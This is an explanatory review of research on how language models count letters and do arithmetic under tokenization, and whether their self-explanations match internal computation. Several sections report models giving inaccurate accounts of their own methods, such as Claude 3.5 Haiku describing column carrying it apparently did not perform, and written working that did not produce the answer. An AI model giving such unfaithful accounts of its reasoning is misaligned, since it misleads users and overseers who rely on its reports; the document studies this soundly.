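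Hiraoka and Inui probed the hidden states after every layer while the models were spelling. Probe accuracy was fair in the early layers, dropped in the middle, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough, a little before the halfway point in Llama 3. In three of the four models, this was also the layer that attended most to the token being spelled. In Llama 3, switching off the 100 neurons that mattered most for each letter position did little harm to the spelling of the first two letters but considerably more to that of the later ones.

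A model can spell a token even when the token's embedding does not contain the spelling. The embedding only has to identify the token, and later layers can then supply the letters, much as they supply "France" when a question mentions Paris. The model has learned to spell on request, but Hiraoka and Inui expect that this success will not carry over to less familiar tasks such as spelling backwards. Their late-layer results need some caution, because the probe read the model just before it wrote each letter, when the earlier letters were already written and the late layers were preparing the next one.

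In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores with a word from what it produces when asked. In 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they compared a sentence that requires no answer, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", with a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". They scored their probes against a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length.

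In every model, the word's own tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters, even when the sentence contained no question. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. That is more than Hiraoka and Inui's results suggest, but the words were shorter and the probe did not have to find letters in the middle. A test word could also end in a token from the probe's training data, such as a common ending, so the probe may have partly recognized tokens rather than letters.

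Asking the question added further information at the end of the prompt, mostly in the second half of the network, and larger models added more. For the last letter, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had less information at the end of the prompt than in the word itself (26 points above the baseline, compared with 31), while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had more (43, compared with 34). The probe could not read word length from the word's tokens at all, but it could read it at the end of the prompt when the question asked for it.

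### Counting letters without writing them out

A model can have information about a word's letters and still fail to count them. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tried to find where counting goes wrong. They studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The base models received unfinished sentences like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and had to give the number as the next token, so they could not spell the word first.

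The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common across the 10,000 prompts, so guessing would give 33%, and the models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" for almost every word, while the Llama base models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. Most of the instruction-trained versions alternated between "1" and "2" and reached around 40%. Accuracy was lower for words with more tokens, but such words also tend to be longer and have more repeated letters.

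Datta and colleagues then looked for the correct count inside the models. For each letter, they collected up to 1,000 words with one occurrence, 1,000 with two and so on, plus 1,000 words without the letter. They ran the words through a model in the usual prompts and saved the hidden states. Their probe multiplies a hidden state **h** by a table of weights *W*:

**z** = *W***h**

The result **z** contains one score for each possible count, and the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts only *W*. Training used 70% of the words, tuning used 15% and the final test used 15%, with no word in more than one group.

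In the early layers of Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was more than 90% accurate at predicting how many times a letter occurs in a single token. At the last token of the word, where the model can combine information from all the word's tokens, the probe was more than 80% accurate at predicting the count for the whole word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. The probe could recover the correct count even when the model then answered incorrectly.

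These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, and each dealt with only one letter. For a rare letter like q, there may be too few words that contain it twice, in which case the probe only has to distinguish none from one.

### Activation patching and the logit difference

A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To study whether it does, Datta and colleagues changed hidden states and measured the effect on the model's answer.

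Accuracy is too coarse for this, since a change may move the model toward the right answer without altering what it writes. They used a finer measure based on logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the correct number minus the average score of the two likeliest wrong answers:

Δ = *L*(correct) − average *L*(wrong)

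Suppose a model is asked how many p's are in "apple", and its scores are 6 for "1", 5 for "2" and 3 for "3". The wrong answers average 4.5, so Δ is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Δ is positive even though the model would answer "1", because the correct answer's score only has to exceed that average.

Activation patching then works as follows.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The number of a's in apple is", where the answer is 1. Save all the hidden states and calculate Δ.
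2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The number of a's in ada is", and calculate Δ again, still counting 1 as correct.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but replace one hidden state with the one saved from the same place in the clean run.
4. Calculate Δ for this patched run and see how far it has moved back toward its value for the clean prompt.

The share restored is (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted). If Δ is 2 for the clean prompt, −1 for the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the replaced state has restored half of the difference. A share of zero means the replaced state had no effect, and a negative share means it moved the model further from the correct answer.

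The researchers replaced the outputs of whole layers and of their parts, including attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer to bring in information from other tokens. They found no head that specialized in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. Small effects, mostly under 5%, were scattered over many layers. One late head in Qwen 2.5 3B consistently made things worse, by 10 to 15%. The researchers used only prompt pairs in which the clean Δ was positive and at least 0.5 above the corrupted Δ, so this part of the study excludes cases where the model did not lean toward the correct answer.

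### Whether late layers suppress the count

The main evidence for suppression comes from a different method, the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from partway through the network into next-token probabilities as if the network ended there. For about 100 wrong answers per model, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of the number the model gave minus the probability of the correct one. This gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap, and its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, added about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all the increase came from the final MLP, which added about 7.5 points.

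They conclude that the models often compute the correct count and that late layers then suppress it. They found the same pattern in the larger and instruction-trained versions. But they selected wrong answers, for which the gap is positive at the end by definition. Early in the network, the gap is near zero because a model usually assigns little probability to any number, so it had to widen somewhere. A gap that widens late could mean that the last layers lower the probability of a correct answer that was ahead. It could also mean that the model settles on a number only at the end, and it is the wrong one. The attention head with a negative effect is some evidence for suppression, but a small effect from one head can't explain accuracy close to chance.

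The count may also be less clearly present than the probes suggest. Datta and colleagues did not run a standard check for probes that learn too much by themselves, arguing that keeping words separate rules out memorization. That is true, but a probe can still use shortcuts. For example, a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so a probe can partly guess the count from the word's length.

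In Acharya and colleagues' data, a word's length helped predict its letter counts. A program that knew only the length got 43.9% of the counts right, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. The probe beat a baseline using such simple facts in only 2 of the 16 models. The researchers then chose words so that length, the number of repeated letters and the letter in question no longer predicted the count. With these words, the probe beat the baseline in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 points.

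The count is therefore present in most of these models, but less clearly than Datta and colleagues' figures imply. On the redesigned questions, the probe was only 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the model itself, and the difference was about the same in small and large models. Some of this difference may exist only because the probe learned from hundreds of examples, while the model was given three.

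Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers another explanation for unused counts, based mainly on questions like "How many cats are in the passage?" In Qwen3-8B, the count was almost perfectly readable, but in a form that the model does not use for its output. A hidden state is like a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The count corresponds to the point's position along one direction, while each digit's score depends on the point's position along another. Garcia found that these directions are almost perpendicular, so a higher count would do little to raise the score of the right digit.

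This proves little on its own, because two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Garcia's retraining experiments are more informative. Retraining only the weights that produce the scores for the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Retraining part of the attention mechanism gave 83.1% in free writing, so part of the problem arose before the output stage. Garcia reports the same mismatch for letter counting. If this is right, the errors can be explained without anything suppressing the count, because the model never properly converts it into an answer.

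### Miscounts where no letters are hidden

Models also miscount when the task doesn't involve spelling. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Each "apple" is one token, so tokenization doesn't obscure the items to be counted.

| Model | Ten apples separated by spaces | Separated by commas |
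|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 |

The smallest Llama model gave the same answer, 8, for other repeated words, but counted ten 1s or ten 0s correctly. In the three models that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong number to MLPs between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. In the smallest Llama, the leading candidate was 12 before one such MLP and 8 after it. Switching that MLP off never produced the correct answer, so it is not the only source of the error. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve.

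A probe could read the number of apples almost perfectly from hidden states in all the failing models, at least in the later layers. But the prompts were identical except for the number of apples, so the last token's position was enough to determine the count. The probe may have been reading position, which the model needs for many other purposes, rather than a count the model had made.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 different items. The models made different kinds of errors. Llama 3.1 70B usually counted too few items. Several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B tended to give a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B counted ten items correctly every time but eleven items only 5% of the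 time.

All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though each random string took about four times as many tokens. If splitting words into pieces caused the counting errors, the random strings should have been harder. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't show that extra tokens help, but it is evidence against tokenization as the cause here. When the models were wrong on lists of common words, a probe could still recover the true count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. In the three models tested, listing the items before giving the number almost eliminated the errors.

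The late layers do not seem to fail in the same way in every model. Partly reversing the output of one late MLP corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-numbered lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the change also introduced more errors than it corrected.

These studies show that a model can miscount even when tokenization isn't the cause, so a miscount of the letters in a word is not by itself evidence that tokenization was the problem. If one of these models said it had miscounted apples because it cannot see letters, it would be wrong. Processing text as tokens wouldn't explain the errors on Venkatesh's lists either, since the tokens were the items to be counted. The studies don't show that letter counting fails for the same reasons as these other counting tasks.

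### Judging the claim "I cannot see letters"

"I cannot see letters" accurately describes a model's input for most words, but it explains an error only if the model lacked the letters it needed. For ordinary words, the evidence is mostly against that. The embeddings contain some of the spelling, later layers can supply much of the rest, and larger models produce more of it when asked for it. Often a better explanation is that the model had information about the spelling but did not turn it into a correct count.

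Missing letter information is a more plausible explanation for errors on unfamiliar strings. *SubTokenTest* (2026) probed Qwen 2.5 7B for letter counts and found the most information for normal words, less for misspelled words, and the least for random letters. This agrees with the experiments in which separating the letters helped most with random strings.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models that had to answer immediately. The largest model in the letter studies has 14 billion parameters. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its errors may have quite different causes. The studies also mostly show that a probe can extract letter information, which doesn't establish that the model could have used it.

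At least one widely used model does use information about the characters in its tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, but it has to track how many characters are already on the line. They found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens and uses the running total to predict the line break. This requires the number of characters in each token but not their identity, so it would not help with counting the r's in "strawberry". Still, a model's statement that it has no access to anything below the level of tokens would be wrong.

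Models trained on these papers could learn to give a more sophisticated excuse for miscounting letters, for example that they had the right count but their late layers suppressed it. That would sound more like introspection than "I cannot see letters" does, but it would be no better evidence of introspection.

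## Arithmetic, digit groups and how models describe their sums

Arithmetic makes it easier to compare a model's explanation with what the model did. Tokenizers split numbers by simpler rules than they use for words, so one can often work out whether the split could have caused a particular error. When a user asks how they got an answer, models readily describe the standard method of adding column by column with carries, which appears many times in their training data. Researchers have checked that description against a model's internal computation for at least one small sum, and the two did not match.

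### How tokenizers group digits

A tokenizer that only merges frequent pairs treats digits like letters. GPT-3, from 2020, had a single token for 710 but none for 711, and it split four-digit numbers in different places depending on which digit groups were common in the tokenizer's training text. Later designers imposed fixed rules for splitting numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) listed the rules in use at the time, and the table adds some newer models.

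| Rule | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent groups only | varies from number to number | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| One digit per token | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 |
| Threes, starting from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Threes, starting from the right | 1 234 567 | Trinity Large, from the company Arcee |

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), which classifies models by their published vocabularies, lists Qwen and Gemma among those that split numbers into single digits. Some companies have changed how their models split numbers. Early Llama models used single digits, but according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer ones have a token for every number of up to three digits.

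Claude's digit grouping has changed too, though outsiders have to infer how. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service in September 2026 to count the tokens in increasingly long numbers for two Claude models. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on. The paper interprets this as groups of three from the left, but notes that the split might change as the number grows. Grouping from the right would change the split this way and give the same counts, since 1234567 takes three tokens either way.

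If a model explains an arithmetic error by saying that it receives digits in groups, the explanation may be true for GPT-5 but is false for Gemma 3.

### Why the direction matters

Here is 1234567 + 89012 with groups of three cut from each end.

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 123 456 7 | 1 234 567 |
| Second number | 890 12 | 89 012 |
| Sum | 132 357 9 | 1 323 579 |

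When digits are grouped in threes from the right, the last group always holds the ones, tens and hundreds, and the group before it always holds the thousands. The model can add 1,234,567 and 89,012 group by group: 567 + 012 is 579, 234 + 89 is 323, and the 1 stays as it is.

Cutting 1234567 and 89012 into groups of three digits from the left gives 123 456 7 and 890 12. The 123 is in units of ten thousand and the 890 is in units of a hundred, so they can't be added directly. To match the first number, the second would have to be cut as 8 901 2. Then 7 + 2 is 9, 456 + 901 is 1,357, which leaves 357 and carries 1, and 123 + 8 + 1 is 132, so the answer is 1323579. To get the middle group, 357, the model has to combine the last two digits of the token 890 with the first digit of the token 12.

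Two numbers of the same length have matching digit groups whether the tokenizer starts from the left or the right. But if their sum is one digit longer, grouping from the left puts its digits out of line with theirs. Singh and Strouse give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouped from the left, the numbers begin with 830 and 352, which add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry from the next group. The answer's first token holds only the first three of those digits, 118, so the 3 begins the second token.

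### The experiment with commas

Singh and Strouse used separators to change how numbers were split into tokens, as in the letter-counting experiments, but their aim was to regroup the digits. In "8,302,080" each comma is a separate token, which forces the tokenizer to group the digits from the right. They gave the models random addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by up to eight solved examples in the same format. With eight examples, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the problems right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

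Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably did not help just because people usually write long numbers with them. The extra tokens probably did not help by giving the model more room to compute either, because separators placed every three digits from the left added just as many tokens and did not help. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help either.

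In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well without commas as with them when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Apart from a handful of malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first one outside the first token, like the 3 in 11831536. The model's wrong digits were fairly haphazard, with only a slight tendency to be off by one. Singh and Strouse did not find the mechanism, but it's hard to see what besides the tokens would make the fourth digit special. The number of carries made no clear difference.

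Their figures imply that GPT-3.5 made 423 errors on the 1,300 problems without commas and 25 with commas. If it had attributed every error without commas to tokenization, that explanation would have been right more than nine times out of ten. The case for blaming tokenization is therefore much stronger here than in letter counting, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 gained more from regrouped digits than from separate letters.

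GPT-3.5 could add the commas itself. When the examples showed it repeating the problem with commas before solving it, the model did almost as well as when the user typed the commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped much less. The model did not need a description of its tokenizer to use this workaround, but it did not use it unprompted.

### What has changed since

The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. Their result has influenced tokenizer design. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites it as the reason for grouping digits from the right, and *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, scores how closely a tokenizer follows right-to-left grouping. OpenAI still grouped digits from the left in GPT-5.

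The best evidence on more recent models is *AI-rithmetic* (2026), by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked models to add 100 pairs of random numbers and write only the answer. All the models got worse as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It still made mistakes, though, because it sometimes didn't run code or miscopied the result.

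Most errors were of two types. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways, so that 555555 + 123456 becomes 5555550 + 123456. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's were mostly carry errors, while the other two models' were mostly misalignments.

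GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every digit token held three digits. This suggests that grouping digits from the left still caused some of its errors. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, the shift was most often three digits. In Gemini and Gemma, which receive each digit as a separate token, it was usually one. In each case the model seems to have slipped by one token. The tokens may determine how far the numbers shift without causing the shift, and the single-digit models tended to misalign numbers more often.

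Close carry errors looked more random. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple probability model in which each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, so a sum with *n* close carries is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, a sum with 15 close carries would be correct about 86% of the time. The probability model fitted Gemma 3 well and the other language models roughly, though several language models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

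These models have since had successors, and the study did not ask any of them to explain its errors.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its computation on a much easier problem. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answered correctly, and the numbers are too short for their digit groups to be misaligned.

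"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two processes that run side by side. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model needs no separate carrying step, because the estimate already places the answer in the nineties.

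When a user asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two processes as when the sum was given on its own.

To get this internal account, the researchers first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can recognize. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature. They then calculated which features contributed to the answer 95, and through which others, and discarded the minor ones.

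Since all this describes the substitute, the researchers checked such accounts by changing features in the real model. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998, which shows that the feature affects the last digit of the model's output.

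The account leaves out a good deal. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, and the method takes as given where the model directs its attention. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases they present capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method could therefore have missed something like a carry, so the evidence that Claude used an estimate and a last-digit rule is better than the evidence that it did not carry at all.

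Claude's explanation was also partly right, since its computation did combine the 6 and the 9. But the rest of the explanation describes the method taught in schools, and nothing in Lindsey and colleagues' account of the computation corresponds to carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process that gave it no insight into its method. That seems likely, but they traced only how the model computed the answer, not how it produced the explanation. Studies of introspection in general are a better test of their suggestion.

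Another model also seems to add without carrying. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism relies on 28 neurons in one layer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, explains that the model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 6 + 8, it computes in parallel that the answer's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Those remainders also fit 4 and 24, so the model needs the remainder after division by 100 too, which is less precise but indicates the answer's rough size. This resembles Claude's combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit. To change Llama's answers by altering its representations of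 these remainders, the researchers had to make them many times stronger than normal, and Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

The school method also runs in the wrong direction for a model that answers immediately. People start with the ones and carry leftward, but a model writes the leftmost digits first. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with three-digit tokens has to produce an answer such as 578 all at once, while one with single-digit tokens writes the 5 first and the other digits afterwards. Either way, the model has to account for any carry into the first digit before it has written the columns that produce the carry.

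### When the model shows its work

An explanation that a model gives after its answer can be wrong without affecting the answer. If the model writes out its steps first, it can use them to produce the answer, and experimenters can test whether it does by altering the steps.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three small models multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication. For 47 × 36, a model would write 282 and 1,410 and add them to get 1,692. The researchers changed one of these products by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 282 becomes 287 and the model writes 1,697, it is adding the written numbers, but if it still writes 1,692, it must have got the answer another way. They used these results to train a probe to recognize from the hidden states which of the two a model is doing, and compared the probe's classifications with whether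 the written steps added up.

| Model | Steps add up, and the answer comes from them | Steps add up, but the answer does not come from them | Answer comes from the steps, but the written sum is wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 53.7% |

When the steps added up, the working was misleading 23% of the time for Gemma, 29% for Qwen3 and 39% for Llama. Hong and colleagues describe these answers as recalled from memory, but a model that doesn't use the written products might instead be calculating the answer from 47 and 36 in some other way. Their test counted a model as following the steps only if its new sum was exactly right, so it would have misclassified a model that added the altered numbers incorrectly.

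The researchers then trained the models with a reward for agreement between their written steps and their internal computation. In multiplication, agreement improved because the models began to use the steps they wrote. A model's description of its method can therefore become accurate because the method changed, without the model gaining any insight into itself.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied carries at three successive training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Probes could read from the hidden states whether a column had received a carry, about equally well at the first and last stages. If the model used this information as the school method does, switching a carry on or off inside the model should have changed one digit of the answer and left the rest alone. The most successful switching technique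 had this effect in only 12.5% of 64 test cases for the finished model and 1.6% for the earliest stage, and another technique never did.

The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton prevented the models from attending to selected parts of their working and measured how much their later predictions changed. In the finished model, blocking statements about carries changed predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements. Models from every stage also got more answers right when using the finished model's working than when using working from earlier stages. So when the finished model writes that it carries a 1, the statement seems to be part of the calculation, though nobody has shown that the model uses a carry internally.

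Work on simpler chains of equations supports the same conclusion, with less certainty. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested an earlier finding that models work out intermediate results while writing the steps, not while reading the question. It found no sign that a model already had the intermediate result before it began to write, but one of its main tests was inconclusive for that stage.

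### When "tokenization" explains an arithmetic error

Tokenization is the right explanation for GPT-3.5's errors on sums whose answers are longer than either number, and the wrong fourth digit is strong evidence of it. Tokenization is a reasonable guess for a current model that groups digits from the left, when the numbers are long and the answer looks as though one of them was shifted by three places. That guess would be more convincing if the model reliably did better when the numbers were written with commas.

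If a model receives numbers as single digits, digit groups can't explain its arithmetic errors. It may still misalign two long numbers, but it would be more accurate to say that it lost track of which digit it was on. Digit groups also can't explain an error in a sum like 36 + 59, whichever method the model uses.

Carry errors usually need a different explanation. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute many addition errors to models looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so that depends in turn on the units column. A model that writes one digit at a time and looks only as far as the tens column can't determine the first digit, and it would have the same difficulty even if every digit had its own token.

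Tokens can still influence where such errors occur. Apart from the wrong fourth digits, nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors were off by one, and 75 of those 77 were in the last digit of a token, where a carry would have to come from the next token. This happened with and without commas, so regrouping the digits does not remove the cause.

"I forgot to carry the 1" may be no better as a self-explanation, because anyone who compared the answer with the correct sum could describe the error that way. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) makes a similar inference when it treats a digit that is too low by one as a carry the model missed internally. This inference assumes that the model otherwise added the column correctly, which the paper checks separately but a model explaining its own error usually does not.

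The first wrong line in a long written calculation helps show whether digit grouping caused the error. If the model miscopied the digits when it set out the columns, the original grouping may be the cause. If the columns are right but the model then writes that 7 + 8 is 14, the grouping is irrelevant, because the model had already separated the digits it needed. Repeating the calculation once with commas isn't enough to test whether grouping matters. Carry errors occur largely by chance, so the second attempt might have been correct without the commas, and it takes many attempts in each format to tell.

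## Tests of whether models foresee their errors

A model that has learned that it tends to miscount letters can warn the user before answering that the answer may be wrong, or it can avoid the error by spelling the word out, numbering the letters or writing a short program. A model could have either the ability to state the risk or the ability to act on it without having the other.

Neither ability shows that a model knows about tokens, because its predictions would also have to vary with how its tokenizer splits the text. GPT-3.5 had trouble with long sums mainly when the answer was longer than both numbers. If it had predicted failure on those sums and success on the others, it would have known something specific about how digit groups affect its arithmetic, even if it could not name the cause. Researchers have mostly run coarser tests of whether models know which kinds of question, or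 which particular questions, they are likely to get wrong.

### Questions meant to make GPT-4 fail

In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a method they called Self-Challenge, which had GPT-4 analyze its own failures and then write new questions that it predicted it would get wrong.

1. The researchers collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. They showed it each question with its own answer and the correct one, and asked why the question had led it astray.
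2. From these analyses, GPT-4 drew up 14 error patterns. Each described a type of question and explained how to write more of them.
3. GPT-4 wrote 40 new questions for each pattern and answered them. People judged the answers, and GPT-4 revised the patterns in light of their comments. After two rounds, the researchers kept eight patterns and dropped those whose questions GPT-4 could mostly answer.
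4. GPT-4 used the eight patterns to write 2,400 questions on 30 random Wikipedia topics. The researchers kept 1,835 that fitted the patterns and had a definite answer.

GPT-4 then got 44.96% of its own questions right. The table shows the results by pattern for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. People graded GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 graded Llama's.

| Pattern | GPT-4 correct | Llama 3 70B correct |
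|---|---|---|
| Complex logic and paradoxes | 68.1% | 30.6% |
| Questions about things that do not exist | 67.6% | 43.6% |
| Bias toward well-known information | 65.6% | 31.2% |
| Complex sentence structure | 57.4% | 32.8% |
| Recursive and unusual patterns | 41.7% | 20.9% |
| Particular dates and events | 38.3% | 15.2% |
| Counting or identifying letters and words | 22.4% | 19.4% |
| Manipulating text | 9.2% | 0.4% |

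GPT-4 was told that each question should make GPT-4 answer incorrectly, so each question was in effect a prediction of failure. About 85% of these predictions were correct for the last two patterns in the table, which include most of the letter tasks, compared with 44% for the other six patterns.

GPT-4 seems well informed about its trouble with letters partly because it had a lot of help. It was given its failures, the correct answers and people's feedback on which new questions worked, and the researchers had removed the patterns that didn't work. The task also didn't require self-knowledge. The prompts called the failing model "GPT-4", and another model given the same list of failures might have found the same patterns. Llama and the other models did worse than GPT-4 on these questions overall, which suggests that GPT-4 had found questions that are hard for language models in general.

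The revised patterns also included harder tasks, such as shifting each letter by an amount that depends on its position. Even a model that knows the spelling can make a mistake at one of the many steps in such a task. Trained annotators still correctly answered about 90% of a sample of 100 questions from the whole set.

The researchers had asked GPT-4 for causes as well as patterns, but it did not mention tokens in any of the eight patterns it gave. For text manipulation, GPT-4 blamed the complexity of the task or limitations in its "processing capabilities", and for counting it said only that it often struggles. Chen and colleagues attributed both weaknesses mainly to tokenization. The strawberry question was not yet famous when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so its training text probably contained much less about tokens and letters than that of later models. That would fit the view that models learn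 the tokenization explanation from their training text.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing how the words were split. When they trained Llama 2 on several hundred of the questions, its text manipulation didn't improve, and they suggested that some of these errors may be built into the models. But letter exercises helped Olmo 3 without any change to its tokenizer, so a few hundred examples may have been too few.

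One of their examples also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an error. GPT-4 had to count the words ending in "s" in a sentence about the ice hockey player Henrik Lundqvist. It correctly answered three but listed "Lundqvist", "as" and "goaltenders", leaving out "is". Tokenization might have hidden the last letter of "Lundqvist", but it probably doesn't explain the omission of "is", because GPT-4 very likely knew how that word ends.

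Llama 3 70B benefited less from the same method. It produced 19 patterns, including "lack of explicit current date" and "pronoun resolution", but none about counting or manipulating text. Since the model did worst at text manipulation, its list would have been a poor guide to its errors with letters. Perhaps the failures in its input included few counting or text manipulation tasks.

### Predicting success before answering

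The most direct way to test whether a model foresees its errors is to ask it to estimate its chance of success on a task, then have it attempt the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks. They switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate.

They measured overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the share of tasks the model solved. Discrimination is the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than a task it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that predicts 90% for every task it goes on to solve and 80% for every task it fails has perfect discrimination.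 But if it solves only half the tasks, its average estimate is 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 points.

Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing where they would succeed from where they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at making this distinction, although successive Claude models did improve.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in sequence, earning a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it accepted only about half. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures but hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues found that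 all the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse than they could have been.

None of these tasks involved counting letters or doing sums, so the results apply to tokenization only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a model that immediately answers a question about letters may expect to be right, rather than be ignoring a risk it knows about.

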